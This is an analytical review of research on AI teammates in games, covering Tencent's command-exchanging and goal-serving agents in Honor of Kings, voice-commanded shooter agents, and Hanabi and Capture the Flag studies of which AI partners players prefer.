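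The number of matches in the other formats is harder to work out. If 15 players each played ten matches, with three on each team, the 3H+2A format would have had 50 matches, or about 17 per type of agent. But a win rate that rounds to 3% requires at least 29 matches. The researchers must have split the matches unevenly, or organised or counted them differently from what their appendix suggests. If each player in the 1H+4A format played 20 matches with each type of agent, instead of 20 in total, the interval for the 12-point improvement would narrow to about 4 to 20 points.

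The study also lacks independence. Tencent built the agents and owns the game, and Tencent's own ethics committee, which Gao and colleagues call a third party, reviewed the experiment. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable. It would also be difficult, because it would require access to the game and hundreds of graphics processors.

Another limitation is that players and agents sent each other commands in every MCC match. The agents may have helped by answering the players' calls, or the players may have improved by going where the much stronger agents told them to. The second explanation would make MCC partly a coaching system. Gao and colleagues did not run a test in which only one side could send commands, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

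### Whose commands did people and agents follow?

The response rates suggest that commands from players and from agents both mattered. MCC agents followed 73.1% of commands from top-1% players and 61.2% from top-30% players. The agents had no data on players' ranks, so they presumably rated fewer of the weaker players' commands as worth following. Top-1% players followed 78.5% of the agents' commands, and top-30% players followed 73.4%.

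Top-1% players followed one another's commands 74.9% of the time, about as often as they followed the agents'. Gao and colleagues conclude that the selector's judgement is close to a good player's. The comparison is a bit loose because at least some of the human figures presumably come from other matches. They also report that top-30% players followed one another's commands 72.3% of the time, but those players had no human teammates in the test.

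Players who respond to a command aren't always obeying it, since a player already on the way to the dragon will appear to follow a call to the dragon. Participants followed 41.1% (top 30%) and 35.7% (top 1%) of the random agents' commands, although they rated most of those commands as unreasonable, so some of these responses were probably coincidental. The gap of 32 to 43 percentage points between random and MCC agents is therefore a better sign of reliance than the 78.5% response rate alone.

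Participants' ratings out of 5 also favoured MCC agents. The first number in each pair is the average for top-1% players and the second is for top-30% players:

| Agent type | How well agents responded | How reasonable agents' commands were | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.2 / 2.3 | None sent | 2.5 / 2.7 |
| Random | 2.5 / 2.7 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| MCC | 4.1 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 4.3 | 4.5 / 4.3 |

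Players thought random agents responded slightly better than standard agents, which did not respond at all, but they liked the random agents far less overall. Gao and colleagues infer that players care less about collaboration than about winning. That is plausible, but random agents also sent bad commands throughout the match, which would irritate players even if they won.

In this study, top-1% players rated MCC agents 2 points higher than standard agents on a five-point scale, and teams with MCC agents also won 12 more matches per hundred. The extra wins alone can't explain most of the difference in ratings. A win can raise a rating by at most 4 points, so if only the result mattered, 12 more wins per hundred matches could raise the average by no more than $0.12 \times 4 = 0.48$ points. The players must also have been reacting to something in the matches themselves, such as the replies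 to their signals or how well the team played before it won or lost.

### Should an AI teammate do as it's told?

MCC agents refused more than a quarter of the calls from some of the game's best players, who still rated them 4.1 out of 5 for how well they responded. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical reason why refusing can help. People sometimes mistakenly give orders that don't serve what they want, so a robot that works out what a person wants and acts on it can do better than one that follows every order literally.

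Whether an agent should reject some of a player's calls depends on how well it judges them. In the earlier example, a sound call adds 6 percentage points to the chance of winning and a bad one subtracts 9. Suppose 70 of a player's 100 calls are sound. An agent that obeys all 100 gains an average of 1.5 points per call. An agent that rejects 24 of the 30 bad calls, but also 7 of the 70 sound ones, gains about 3.2. An agent with poor judgement that rejects 12 bad calls and 28 sound ones gains only 0.9, so it would do better to obey every call. Milli and colleagues similarly found that robots perform worse when they have the wrong model of what the person cares about, and suggest that robots should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience.

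Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though they didn't test a fully obedient agent with people. Their random agents chose at random between the human's plan and their own, which is more like indecision than obedience. The closest evidence is that pushing the execution network harder to complete commands eventually led to more deaths and fewer wins.

MCC's selector estimates kills, gold, towers and the other things that earned points in training, whereas the robot in Milli and colleagues' theory tries to work out what the person wants. If a player calls for help with a risky attack because it would be fun, the selector's estimate doesn't include the fun. The MCC group's later study, *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), trains an agent to help with the player's own goals as well.

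A refusal is also hard for the player to interpret. MCC agents can send signals of their own, but they can't explain why they stayed in the top lane, for example. The player may not know whether the agent judged the command to be bad or had a more useful task to do. Human teammates who use only signals leave the same doubt, though they can also type "no".

### Giving orders in ordinary language

Speech could carry both the details that MCC discards and the reasons it can't send. Wei and colleagues built a system for the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite that turns a spoken order into text. A small language model then splits the text into actions and targets, and passes the order to a larger model if its confidence is low. The larger model writes a short program from ready-made actions such as moving, attacking and opening a door. Another component uses the player's position and the direction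 they are facing to help find the right object in the game.

The speaking agent responded correctly to 87.2% of 2,550 commands collected from 100 sessions, with an average delay of about 0.6 seconds. Wei and colleagues also asked 24 regular players to compare it with random human teammates, AI teammates controlled through a command wheel, and playing alone. Players most often chose the speaking agent or human teammates as the most enjoyable and the most helpful for winning. AI teammates controlled through the command wheel did worst on most questions.

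These answers don't show that spoken commands win more matches, because the researchers asked for opinions and did not report win rates. They also chose people who had already used the system, who are more likely to like it. The design has no equivalent of MCC's selector, so the 87.2% measures whether the agent understood an order, not whether following it was a good idea. Another Tencent shooter agent can refuse orders, according to Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*. It divides the work much as MCC does, with a language and vision model deciding what to do and a faster system trained by reinforcement learning controlling the character.

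Wei and colleagues think their method could work in MOBAs with new training data and a list of the game's objects. A delay of 0.6 seconds would matter little for a plan that lasts 20 seconds, but it would be far too long for dodging an attack. Deciding which orders to follow is probably harder, since helping one player with the dragon may require four teammates to abandon three lanes.

Language models have improved at that kind of decision. *Think in Games* (Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training them to choose strategies in Honor of Kings and explain each choice step by step. TechNode's *Tencent tests new framework that trains AI models to think strategically* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way made the correct strategic decision 90.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models*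 trains a model to predict how an Honor of Kings match will develop after a given action and to justify the prediction in words. A teammate that could do this might refuse a bad call to attack the dragon and explain that the enemy jungler is waiting there.

Neither method tests teamwork with people. A correct strategic decision in a recorded match doesn't show that a player would understand the explanation in time or accept it. Other researchers have tried AI systems that communicate with players in words, but not as teammates in a MOBA. The voice companion in *LeagueBot* (2026) discusses decisions with League of Legends players but controls no hero. *Adaptive Command* (2025) lets StarCraft II players give instructions in words, and expert players rated it lower than novices did. The 2023 win rates still appear to be the only ones available for MOBA teams that exchange commands with AI teammates.

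## Can an agent be trained to serve the player's own goals, and what does it cost in wins?

MCC does not account for a player's personal goals. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, from the same group at Tencent, introduces a method that does, called Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG). It retrains an agent that already plays to win so that it also helps one human teammate with personal goals, such as a high individual score. In tests with 30 Honor of Kings players, people got closer to those goals with the retrained agents and rated the matches much higher. They won four or five fewer matches per hundred, but the tests were too small to show that the drop was real.

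In a toy example from the study, a human and an agent stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and their task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle towards the human and take the coin itself, or pull the obstacle back and let the human take it. The team succeeds either way, so an ordinary agent, trained only to succeed, has no incentive to let the human take the coin.

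### What the players wanted

The researchers asked 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, what they wanted to achieve in a match. Each could vote for up to five of eight listed goals and add their own. A high MVP ("most valuable player") score, which rates how well an individual played, got the most votes, ahead of winning. The rest of the top five were taking part in team fights, achieving highlights such as a double kill, and collecting resources. Getting more kills, dying less and seeing more of the map got fewer votes.

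The votes show how many players want something but don't measure how much they want it. Someone who cares mostly about winning but would also like a good score casts one vote for each. The survey therefore doesn't show that players would give up wins for a better score, which is the trade that comes with RLHG.

The researchers turned the four personal goals into points. For the MVP score, they scored the human's kills, assists, deaths, damage to enemy heroes and health exactly as they scored the agent's. A highlight earned 2 points, while a boost from one of the main jungle monsters and a healing item each earned 1. The human earned up to 1 point for participation in team fights.

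### Why adding the player's points fails

The obvious way to make an agent care about these goals is to add the human's points to its own. If $G$ is what the agent will earn from now on and $G^H$ is what the human will earn, training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[G + \alpha G^H\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a human's point counts compared with one of the agent's. The researchers used $\alpha = 2$. They trained an agent this way for comparison and called it Human Reward Enhancement (HRE).

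But the human earns many of these points without the agent's help. Suppose the human kills two enemies alone in the top lane, earning 1 point for each kill and 2 for the highlight. With $\alpha = 2$, the agent receives 8 points for this, even if it was clearing minions on the other side of the map. Destroying the enemy's base is worth only 4. Training subtracts the points the human was expected to earn, but an unexpected double kill still reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time.

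Staying close to the human also earns the agent a large reward. An agent that kills an enemy alone earns 1 point. If the human assists, it earns 2 more, so the kill is worth three times as much. The poster for *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* shows the resulting agent following the human for the entire match. Such an agent isn't clearing minions or defending towers, and its team loses. HRE's win rate in simulation was so low that the researchers left it out of the tests with people.

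### Counting only what the agent adds

RLHG is designed to separate the agent's contribution from what the human would have achieved anyway. It does this in two stages, using JueWu-SL, a model that imitates top-1% players, in place of the human.

In the first stage, the stand-in plays with WuKong agents that are not learning. The researchers record how many points the stand-in earns and train a network to predict this from the state of the match, $s$. The prediction, $V^{0}_H(s)$, is the baseline.

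In the second stage, the baseline network stops learning and the agent starts. The human gain from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G^H \mid s,a\right] - V^{0}_H(s)$$

In other words, it is how much better the human should do after this action than with ordinary WuKong teammates. Another network estimates $\hat\Delta(s)$, the average gain from those actions that help at all. The agent then learns by following the gradient

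$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\left(A(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\Delta(s_t,a_t) - \hat\Delta(s_t)\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a_t$ given what it observes, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change to the network that makes the action more likely. The expression in the large brackets sets the strength of that change and reverses it if negative. $A$ measures how much better than usual the action is for the agent's own points.

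Suppose the human is about to fight near a jungle monster and would earn 1.0 point from here with WuKong teammates. The agent has four options (the numbers are invented):

| Agent's action | Human's expected points | Human gain | Gain minus the average positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the fight | 1.8 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Leave the monster for the human | 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Clear minions elsewhere | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
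| Take the monster | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

Two of the actions have positive gains, which average 0.5 if the agent currently chooses them equally often. The gain from joining the fight is 0.3 above that average, which $\alpha$ doubles to 0.6. If joining is 0.4 worse than usual for the agent's own points, the total is still +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to join. If clearing minions is an average choice for the agent's own points, its total is −1.0, so the agent becomes less likely to do it.

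In the same example, joining gives the human 0.8 points more than clearing minions does. The agent counts each of the human's points as two of its own, so it should prefer joining as long as it loses fewer than 1.6 of its own points by doing so. Some loss of wins is therefore built into the method.

The researchers found that training only to help people hurt the agent's ability to win, so they split the second stage evenly between matches with the stand-in and matches between teams of agents. An on-off input called the task gate signals which kind of match is being played, so one network learns to play both ways. The agent also receives a summary of the human's recent behaviour, which lets it adapt to different people. The two stages took 12 and 40 hours on a cluster of 288 graphics processors.

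### What happened in simulation

Four agents of each type played 10,000 matches with the stand-in as their fifth teammate, against four WuKong agents and another stand-in. Both HRE and RLHG agents improved the stand-in's results on all four personal goals, and RLHG agents did best on most of them. RLHG agents won slightly less often than WuKong agents, while HRE agents won far less often. RLHG agents also followed the stand-in more than WuKong agents did, but the researchers observed that most of this following was useful.

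HRE's failure is surprising because, on paper, it pursues the same objective as RLHG. RLHG subtracts different quantities from the human's points than HRE does, but these depend only on the situation, not on the agent's action. In the example, joining the fight stays 0.8 human points ahead of clearing minions whatever number you subtract from both. By a standard result, such a subtraction doesn't change the average direction of learning. RLHG also did better than HRE on winning and on most of the human's goals, which suggests that HRE learned badly rather than striking a different balance.

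The difference probably comes from noise in training. RLHG's baseline has settled before the agent starts to learn, whereas HRE's keeps changing with the agent. RLHG also credits an action for its contribution to the human only if it beats the average helpful action. The researchers did not test these two features separately. A lucky double kill by the human can still look like a gain under RLHG, and only averaging over many matches removes that error.

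The researchers also varied $\alpha$. Raising it improved the stand-in's personal results but lowered the win rate. When it was too high, the team lost so often that the MVP score fell too, so even a player who cares only about their own score needs teammates who can win.

### Results with people

The same 30 players each played 20 matches, with either four WuKong or four RLHG agents as teammates. As in the MCC tests, the researchers slowed the agents' reactions. The opponents were again four WuKong agents and one stand-in, so the win rates aren't comparable with those reported by Gao and colleagues, who used five agents as opponents.

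| Result per match | Top 1%, WuKong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, WuKong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |

Top-30% players with RLHG agents did better on all four personal goals than top-1% players with WuKong agents. This is encouraging because the RLHG agents still helped weaker players after training only with a stand-in that plays like a top-1% player.

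In a hundred matches with RLHG agents, a top-1% player had about 34 more highlights and about five fewer wins, while a top-30% player had 38 more highlights and four fewer wins. Whether the extra highlights are worth the lost wins depends on the player, but the evidence for the gain in highlights is very different from the evidence for the loss in wins.

#### Was the drop in wins real?

Each skill group had 15 players with 20 matches each, or 300 matches in total. The study assigned the agents at random and doesn't report an even split, but an even split would give each agent 150 matches in each group. All four win rates are consistent with this, at 78, 70, 51 and 45 wins out of 150.

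By the same calculation as for MCC, the 5.3-point drop for top-1% players has a 95% interval from about a 17-point loss to a 6-point gain ($p \approx 0.36$). For top-30% players, the 4-point drop has an interval from about a 15-point loss to a 7-point gain ($p \approx 0.46$). Averaging the two groups gives a 4.7-point drop, with an interval from a 12-point loss to a 3-point gain ($p \approx 0.24$). Chance could easily produce drops like these. An 80% chance of detecting a true five-point drop would have required nearly 1,600 matches with each agent.

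The drop is probably still real, because RLHG agents also won slightly less often in the simulated matches, where there were far more games, and the win rate fell further as $\alpha$ rose. The size of the drop in games with people is uncertain and could be close to zero or more than ten percentage points.

#### Were the personal gains real?

The evidence for most of the personal gains is much stronger. The study reports a standard deviation, a measure of spread, with each average. For the top-1% players, who averaged 0.53 highlights with WuKong, it is 0.21. This presumably describes how much the 15 players' own averages differed. It can't be the spread across matches, because highlights come in whole numbers, and an average of 0.53 would then need a standard deviation of at least about 0.5.

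On that reading, the MVP score rose by about five standard errors for top-1% players and seven for top-30% players. Highlights and participation each rose by more than three standard errors in both groups. Resources rose by only about one, which on its own could be luck. Every player tried both agents, so comparing each player's results with one agent to their results with the other might settle this, but that would require the individual data.

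#### How players rated the agents

After each match, players answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Top 1%, WuKong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, WuKong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonable was the agents' behaviour? | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| How much did they help with your own goals? | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| How was the gaming experience? | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
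| What is your overall preference? | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

The margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the differences are clear. Winning can't explain them, because RLHG teams won less often. Going by the earlier calculation for MCC, if players rated only the result, a 5.3-percentage-point drop in win rate should have lowered the ratings by up to 0.2 points, but they rose by more than a point. Players also earned slightly less money, because they got an extra $2 for each win.

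For the last two questions, a score of 3 meant close to playing with human teammates, so top-1% players rated WuKong about the same as human teammates and RLHG as better. They were comparing the agents with human teammates they remembered, who probably included quitters and people who shouted at them. The comparison is still useful because nobody in the study played with human teammates.

Top-30% players rated WuKong, a very strong teammate, at 2.10 for help with their own goals, where 2 meant that the agents slightly reduced their ability to achieve them. One participant wrote that WuKong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". Another said the RLHG agents often helped with what the player wanted to do, "and this feeling is amazing".

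The instructions may have exaggerated the difference. Players read in the consent form that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, and a tutorial screen showed which goals those were. But they played half their matches with WuKong agents, which weren't trained to do this. Players may have rated WuKong lower partly because they didn't get the help they had been told to expect. Repeating the test without mentioning personal goals to players would show how much of the difference remains.

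### The monster the agent leaves behind

In one recorded case, a player wants to kill a jungle monster that an agent is close enough to take. The WuKong agent competes for the monster and gets it, but the retrained RLHG agent leaves it for the player, who collects the reward. The gain network's estimate is positive while the RLHG agent holds back and peaks when the player gets the monster.

In another case, the player goes to the top lane. The WuKong agent does not follow, and the player achieves nothing there, but the RLHG agent follows and helps in the fight, which lets the player earn a highlight.

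WuKong's behaviour makes sense for winning. An agent that plays better than the human can probably do more with the monster's boost, so taking it strengthens the team. But players of these games are often annoyed when a teammate takes a monster from them, and they can't tell whether the agent did it for the team's benefit or only its own. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar courtesy in a simpler target-interception game, where some agents left certain targets for the human.

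### Do four scores amount to enjoyment?

The researchers say they aimed to show that an agent could serve a given set of goals, not to define people's goals accurately. The goals they used are all things the game can count, and don't include learning a new hero, joking with friends or winning a fight unaided. A highlight earns 2 points whether the player outplayed two enemies or finished off two that the agents had nearly killed, and some players would enjoy the second kind much less.

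Every player also got help with the same four goals in the same proportions. *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of an AI companion in a virtual reality puzzle game, suggests this may not suit everyone. In interviews, players who cared about results wanted brief, efficient exchanges, while players who cared about the story wanted expressive ones. Competitive players' preferences also varied, depending on whether they valued efficiency, control or cooperation. The game is very different from a MOBA, but Honor of Kings players probably differ from one another at least as much.

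Players' ratings of the experience rose along with the four scores, which is some evidence that the scores reflect what players wanted. But the study can't show which goal mattered, or whether any of them did. Players may have liked having a teammate who paid attention to them, which would fit the complaints about being ignored. Testing an agent that accompanied the player without raising their scores would help to separate the two explanations.

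The researchers suggest learning the goals from players' feedback instead of fixing them in advance. *CollabBench* (2026), which has a co-author at Tencent, partly does this with language models. It rewards agents both for finishing the task and for how their partner is likely to feel. A language model sets the second reward by scoring each step for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy towards a simulated partner with a particular personality. Without this second reward, the agents finished tasks efficiently but gradually stopped communicating, as if they were playing alone.

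Fifteen people then tried three versions of the agent in a household game about finding and delivering objects. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the original model. People rated the version with the feelings reward much higher, and described the trained version without it as efficient but cold. The researchers conclude that the extra reward did no serious harm to efficiency, but with only 15 people, the test could have missed a modest loss, as could the RLHG test. The household game also has no opponents, so time spent being kind does little harm. A language model's score is only a proxy for enjoyment, and an agent might learn to raise it without making people enjoy the game more.

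Another approach avoids choosing goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes they want, and to step aside for important decisions. The method raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline assistant. In a MOBA, this might mean keeping the player alive and well equipped so they can choose what to do next. Nobody appears to have tried it with MOBA players.

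### What happens to the other people on the team?

In every RLHG match, four agents served one human, so no other person could lose out. Many real teams would have two or three people, who would compete for several of the goals because only one player can collect a given monster's boost or be credited with a given kill. An agent that leaves a monster for one player may deprive another who was already walking towards it. The researchers leave the problem of helping several people at once to future work.

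Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this kind of side effect in small simulated worlds. Each contained a user, a bystander and an assistant trained only to help the user, with boxes that could block the way. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with an assistant that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and training, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds. (The 96% comes from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. Without that power, the highest figure was 61%.)

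The assistants could harm the bystander without having a reason to. In one world, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user didn't need to go to that corner. A MOBA agent trained to serve one player might walk past another player who is losing a fight.

Agents have more reason to help everyone in a MOBA, where all five teammates win or lose together, than in these worlds, where the bystander had separate goals. An RLHG agent still earns its ordinary points, so it has some incentive to keep other teammates alive, but not to help them get highlights or higher MVP scores.

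You could instead add up the gains of everyone on the team. Yang and colleagues tried an objective that counted the user's and the bystander's influence equally. It increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 worlds where the ordinary assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They found no obvious way to choose the weights, and a game company would face the same problem with three human teammates who all want the monster. No people took part in these simulations, so we don't know how much a neglected teammate would notice or mind.

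### Switching between helping and winning

The task gate used in training also offers a way to limit the cost in wins. WuKong already has a network that estimates how well the match is going. The researchers rescaled this estimate and compared it with a threshold $\xi$:

$$\text{gate} = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{help the human}) & \text{if the estimate is above } \xi \\ 0 \ (\text{play to win}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

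With a threshold of 0.6, an agent would leave the monster for the player at an estimate of 0.7 and take it at 0.5. At a threshold of 0 the agent always helps, and at 1 it never does. In matches with the stand-in, raising the threshold increased the win rate but reduced help with personal goals. The researchers suggest setting it to each player's preference, but they did not test the switch with people.

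Under this rule, players get help when their team is comfortably ahead and lose it when the match gets difficult, which is when they may want it most. Weaker players, whose teams are behind more often, would get less help than strong ones. A player might also see a teammate that had been helping for ten minutes suddenly start taking every monster, and not know why.

Newer methods allow finer control. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents at Sony whose style the user can adjust during play. The agent's reward is

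$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_{\text{style},i}$$

Each weight $\theta_i$ sets the importance of one style, such as saving tyres in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 or using a particular weapon in Horizon Forbidden West. The weights vary during training and the agent receives them as input, so it learns to play at many settings. A user can then choose how much speed to give up for longer-lasting tyres. RLHG, by contrast, fixes $\alpha$ before training and leaves only an on-off switch afterwards.

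A MOBA version could have a dial for each of the four personal goals. A player who loved highlights and didn't care about monsters could set the highlights dial high and the monsters dial to zero. But combining several dials may be difficult. In Horizon, many of the 18 styles conflicted, and training with random mixtures of them worked poorly, so Capobianco and colleagues mostly trained one style at a time. Their agents also play alone against the game or race against other cars, whereas a teammate would have to follow the player's settings while the player was also changing the match.

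## Do players prefer the teammate that wins?

Players in the RLHG study preferred the retrained agents even though teams with those agents won slightly less often. People may want a partner they can read and influence enough to accept a lower score.

Two comparisons can help show whether players care more about winning or about having a teammate that is easy to read. If two agents do equally well with people, winning can't explain a preference for one of them. If the agent that is easier to read does worse, players who care mainly about winning should choose the other. There is some evidence of both kinds from the card game Hanabi, and it mostly favours the agent that is easier to read. In a shooter, though, players rated a very strong agent as more collaborative than human players.

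### Equal scores and unequal ratings in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Three wrongly played cards end the game. The score is the sum of the top cards of the piles, so the maximum is 25.

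A hint rarely contains enough information by itself. If your partner tells you that one of your cards is red, you still don't know whether it is safe to play. But your partner chose to use a token on that card, which probably means you should play it. Good teams rely heavily on conventions like this.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents. One learned through Other-Play, a method Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed to stop agents from relying on arbitrary habits. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. In earlier tests, the Other-Play agent averaged 24.1 points with copies of itself and 22.5 with unfamiliar agents, while SmartBot averaged 23.0 with copies of itself. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to like it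 more.

Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants. Each person received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50, so they had some reason to care about the score.

The study found no significant difference in score between the agents ($p = 0.71$). But when participants compared the two, they favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted, understood and found reliable. Opinions were split on the eighth, mental effort. Comments suggested that playing with Other-Play sometimes took little effort because people had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

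Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. This is the closest the study comes to showing that people will give up points for a partner they like better. But these three stand out because of their high scores, and the cards were shuffled differently each time, so some of the gap was probably luck.

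Participants also said that SmartBot was the better Hanabi player, so they may have chosen the partner they believed to be stronger. Their ratings of how well an agent was playing did not correlate significantly with the score. People may well want a strong teammate but be poor at recognising one, especially when its good moves look like mistakes.

The 19 participants who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise familiar situations and act on them, which an unpredictable partner makes impossible. Novices have no conventions of their own, so they have less reason to be annoyed. Other-Play training also assumes that a partner has prepared for strangers in the same way, which human players haven't. Some Other-Play agents still develop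 private codes, such as using a colour hint to signal that they will discard their fifth card.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, added human partners to the comparison. In their Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent trained by playing with the rule-based one. On a cooperativeness scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the human 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the trained agent 2.4. The gap between the human and the rule-based agent was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the gap between the two agents was more than five times that.

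This fits the idea that people like a partner whose moves make sense to them, but playing strength could also explain it. Attig and colleagues point out that agents that learn with only one partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. Before filling in the questionnaire, the students also learned whether each partner had been a person or a program, which may have raised the human's rating.

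### What predicts which agents people like?

Two agents are too few to show why people preferred one of them. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people and eight agents. The researchers collected publicly available agents and had every pair play together. They calculated measures of each agent's behaviour from these games, then checked which measures matched the ratings people later gave.

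The score that a person and an agent achieved together was a weak predictor of the person's rating, with a correlation of 0.35. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random, and without it the correlation fell to 0.20. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two games is also the higher-rated one is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.35 between score and rating, the higher-scoring of two teammates would also get the higher rating 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.20, this falls to 56%, and chance alone would give 50%. How varied an agent's actions were, and how often it made a move clearly worse than another available one, predicted ratings better than the score did. An agent's results with unrelated AI partners did not reliably predict ratings.

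In the study, some agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated, so the 2021 result doesn't mean that people dislike agents that learn. Off-belief learning discourages an agent from finding hidden meanings in its partner's moves. In the method's simplest form, the agent acts almost entirely on what the game itself reveals, so it takes a hint about a red card to mean that the card is red and little else. People can follow this kind of play without knowing the agent's habits.

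These correlations are far from enough to predict how people will rate a new agent. The experiment had only eight agents, so any measure of an agent's own behaviour has only eight values, however many people take part. One unusual agent can therefore create or hide a pattern, as the random agent did with the score correlation.

### When a helpful partner takes away the fun

Players may also want to influence what happens, not just understand it. In *Sarah and Sally*, Cerny (2015) tested a cooperative puzzle game with an AI sidekick. Its puzzles were hard for people but easy for the program, which ensured the sidekick would be competent. In a survey of 28 online players, people found it likeable and helpful but enjoyed the game more when they controlled the sidekick themselves.

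Working out the solution is most of the fun in a puzzle game, so a partner that already knows it may leave the player with little to do. A MOBA player still has a hero to control, and can't also control the other four. The closest a MOBA comes to this problem is probably a match that four superhuman agents win while the player watches.

Game developers must consider enjoyment as well as strength. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Electronic Arts, separates an agent's skill, or how efficiently it completes its task, from its style, loosely described as how a player engages with the game and what makes it enjoyable. The paper argues that agents that cooperate with people need an especially delicate balance of the two. The right amount of skill also depends on the person. A very weak opponent can suit a beginner but becomes boring after a few matches.

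Zhao and colleagues measured what their agents did and relied on designers, who played with the agents and judged the experience, because a studio can't observe players' engagement before a game's launch. In one of their four case studies, agents played through different careers in The Sims Mobile to check whether the careers were similarly difficult. The researchers did not test whether players preferred one balance to another, so the paper provides little evidence of what players will give up for a win, though it is useful evidence of what developers care about.

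### A strong agent that people found collaborative

DeepMind's tests with Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooter Quake III Arena, are the best evidence on the other side. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes tests with 40 people who had experience of first-person games. Each played seven games with and against a random mixture of people and agents. The researchers did not tell them which types of agent they were playing with, and the players could not communicate.

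In a study of *Capture the Flag* by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), AI agents were much stronger than human players. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people did. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won just 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

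The agents' training may help explain why people rated them as collaborative. Thirty agents learned together, with teammates and opponents drawn from the group, so each had to cope with partners that played differently. They started with equal rewards for their own captures and their teammate's, although these rewards changed during training. Agents often followed their teammates midway through training, but mostly stopped later as they found more useful ways to divide the work. People rated them as collaborative even though they did not stay at the human's side, unlike the HRE agents in Honor of Kings, which followed the human for the whole match.

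The survey is hard to evaluate because DeepMind published neither the questions nor the scores. The human players were strangers who couldn't speak to each other, so they lacked one of a person's main advantages as a teammate. Players may also have rated agents as "collaborative" partly because they were good at capturing flags. The result shows that a very strong agent need not be unpleasant to play with, but because the survey compared agents with people, it doesn't show that players would choose a strong agent over a weaker one they understood better.

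### How far do these results apply to a MOBA?

The games differ in ways that affect how much a player needs to understand a teammate:

| | Hanabi | Capture the Flag | MOBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Turns | Real time, five minutes | Real time, usually much longer |
| What players can't see | Their own cards | Anything outside their view | Enemies out of their team's sight |
| Team size | Two in these studies | Two in the human tests | Usually five |
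| Opponent | None | People and agents | Usually five people |
| Communication | Hints that cost a token | None in the human tests | Signals, text and sometimes voice |

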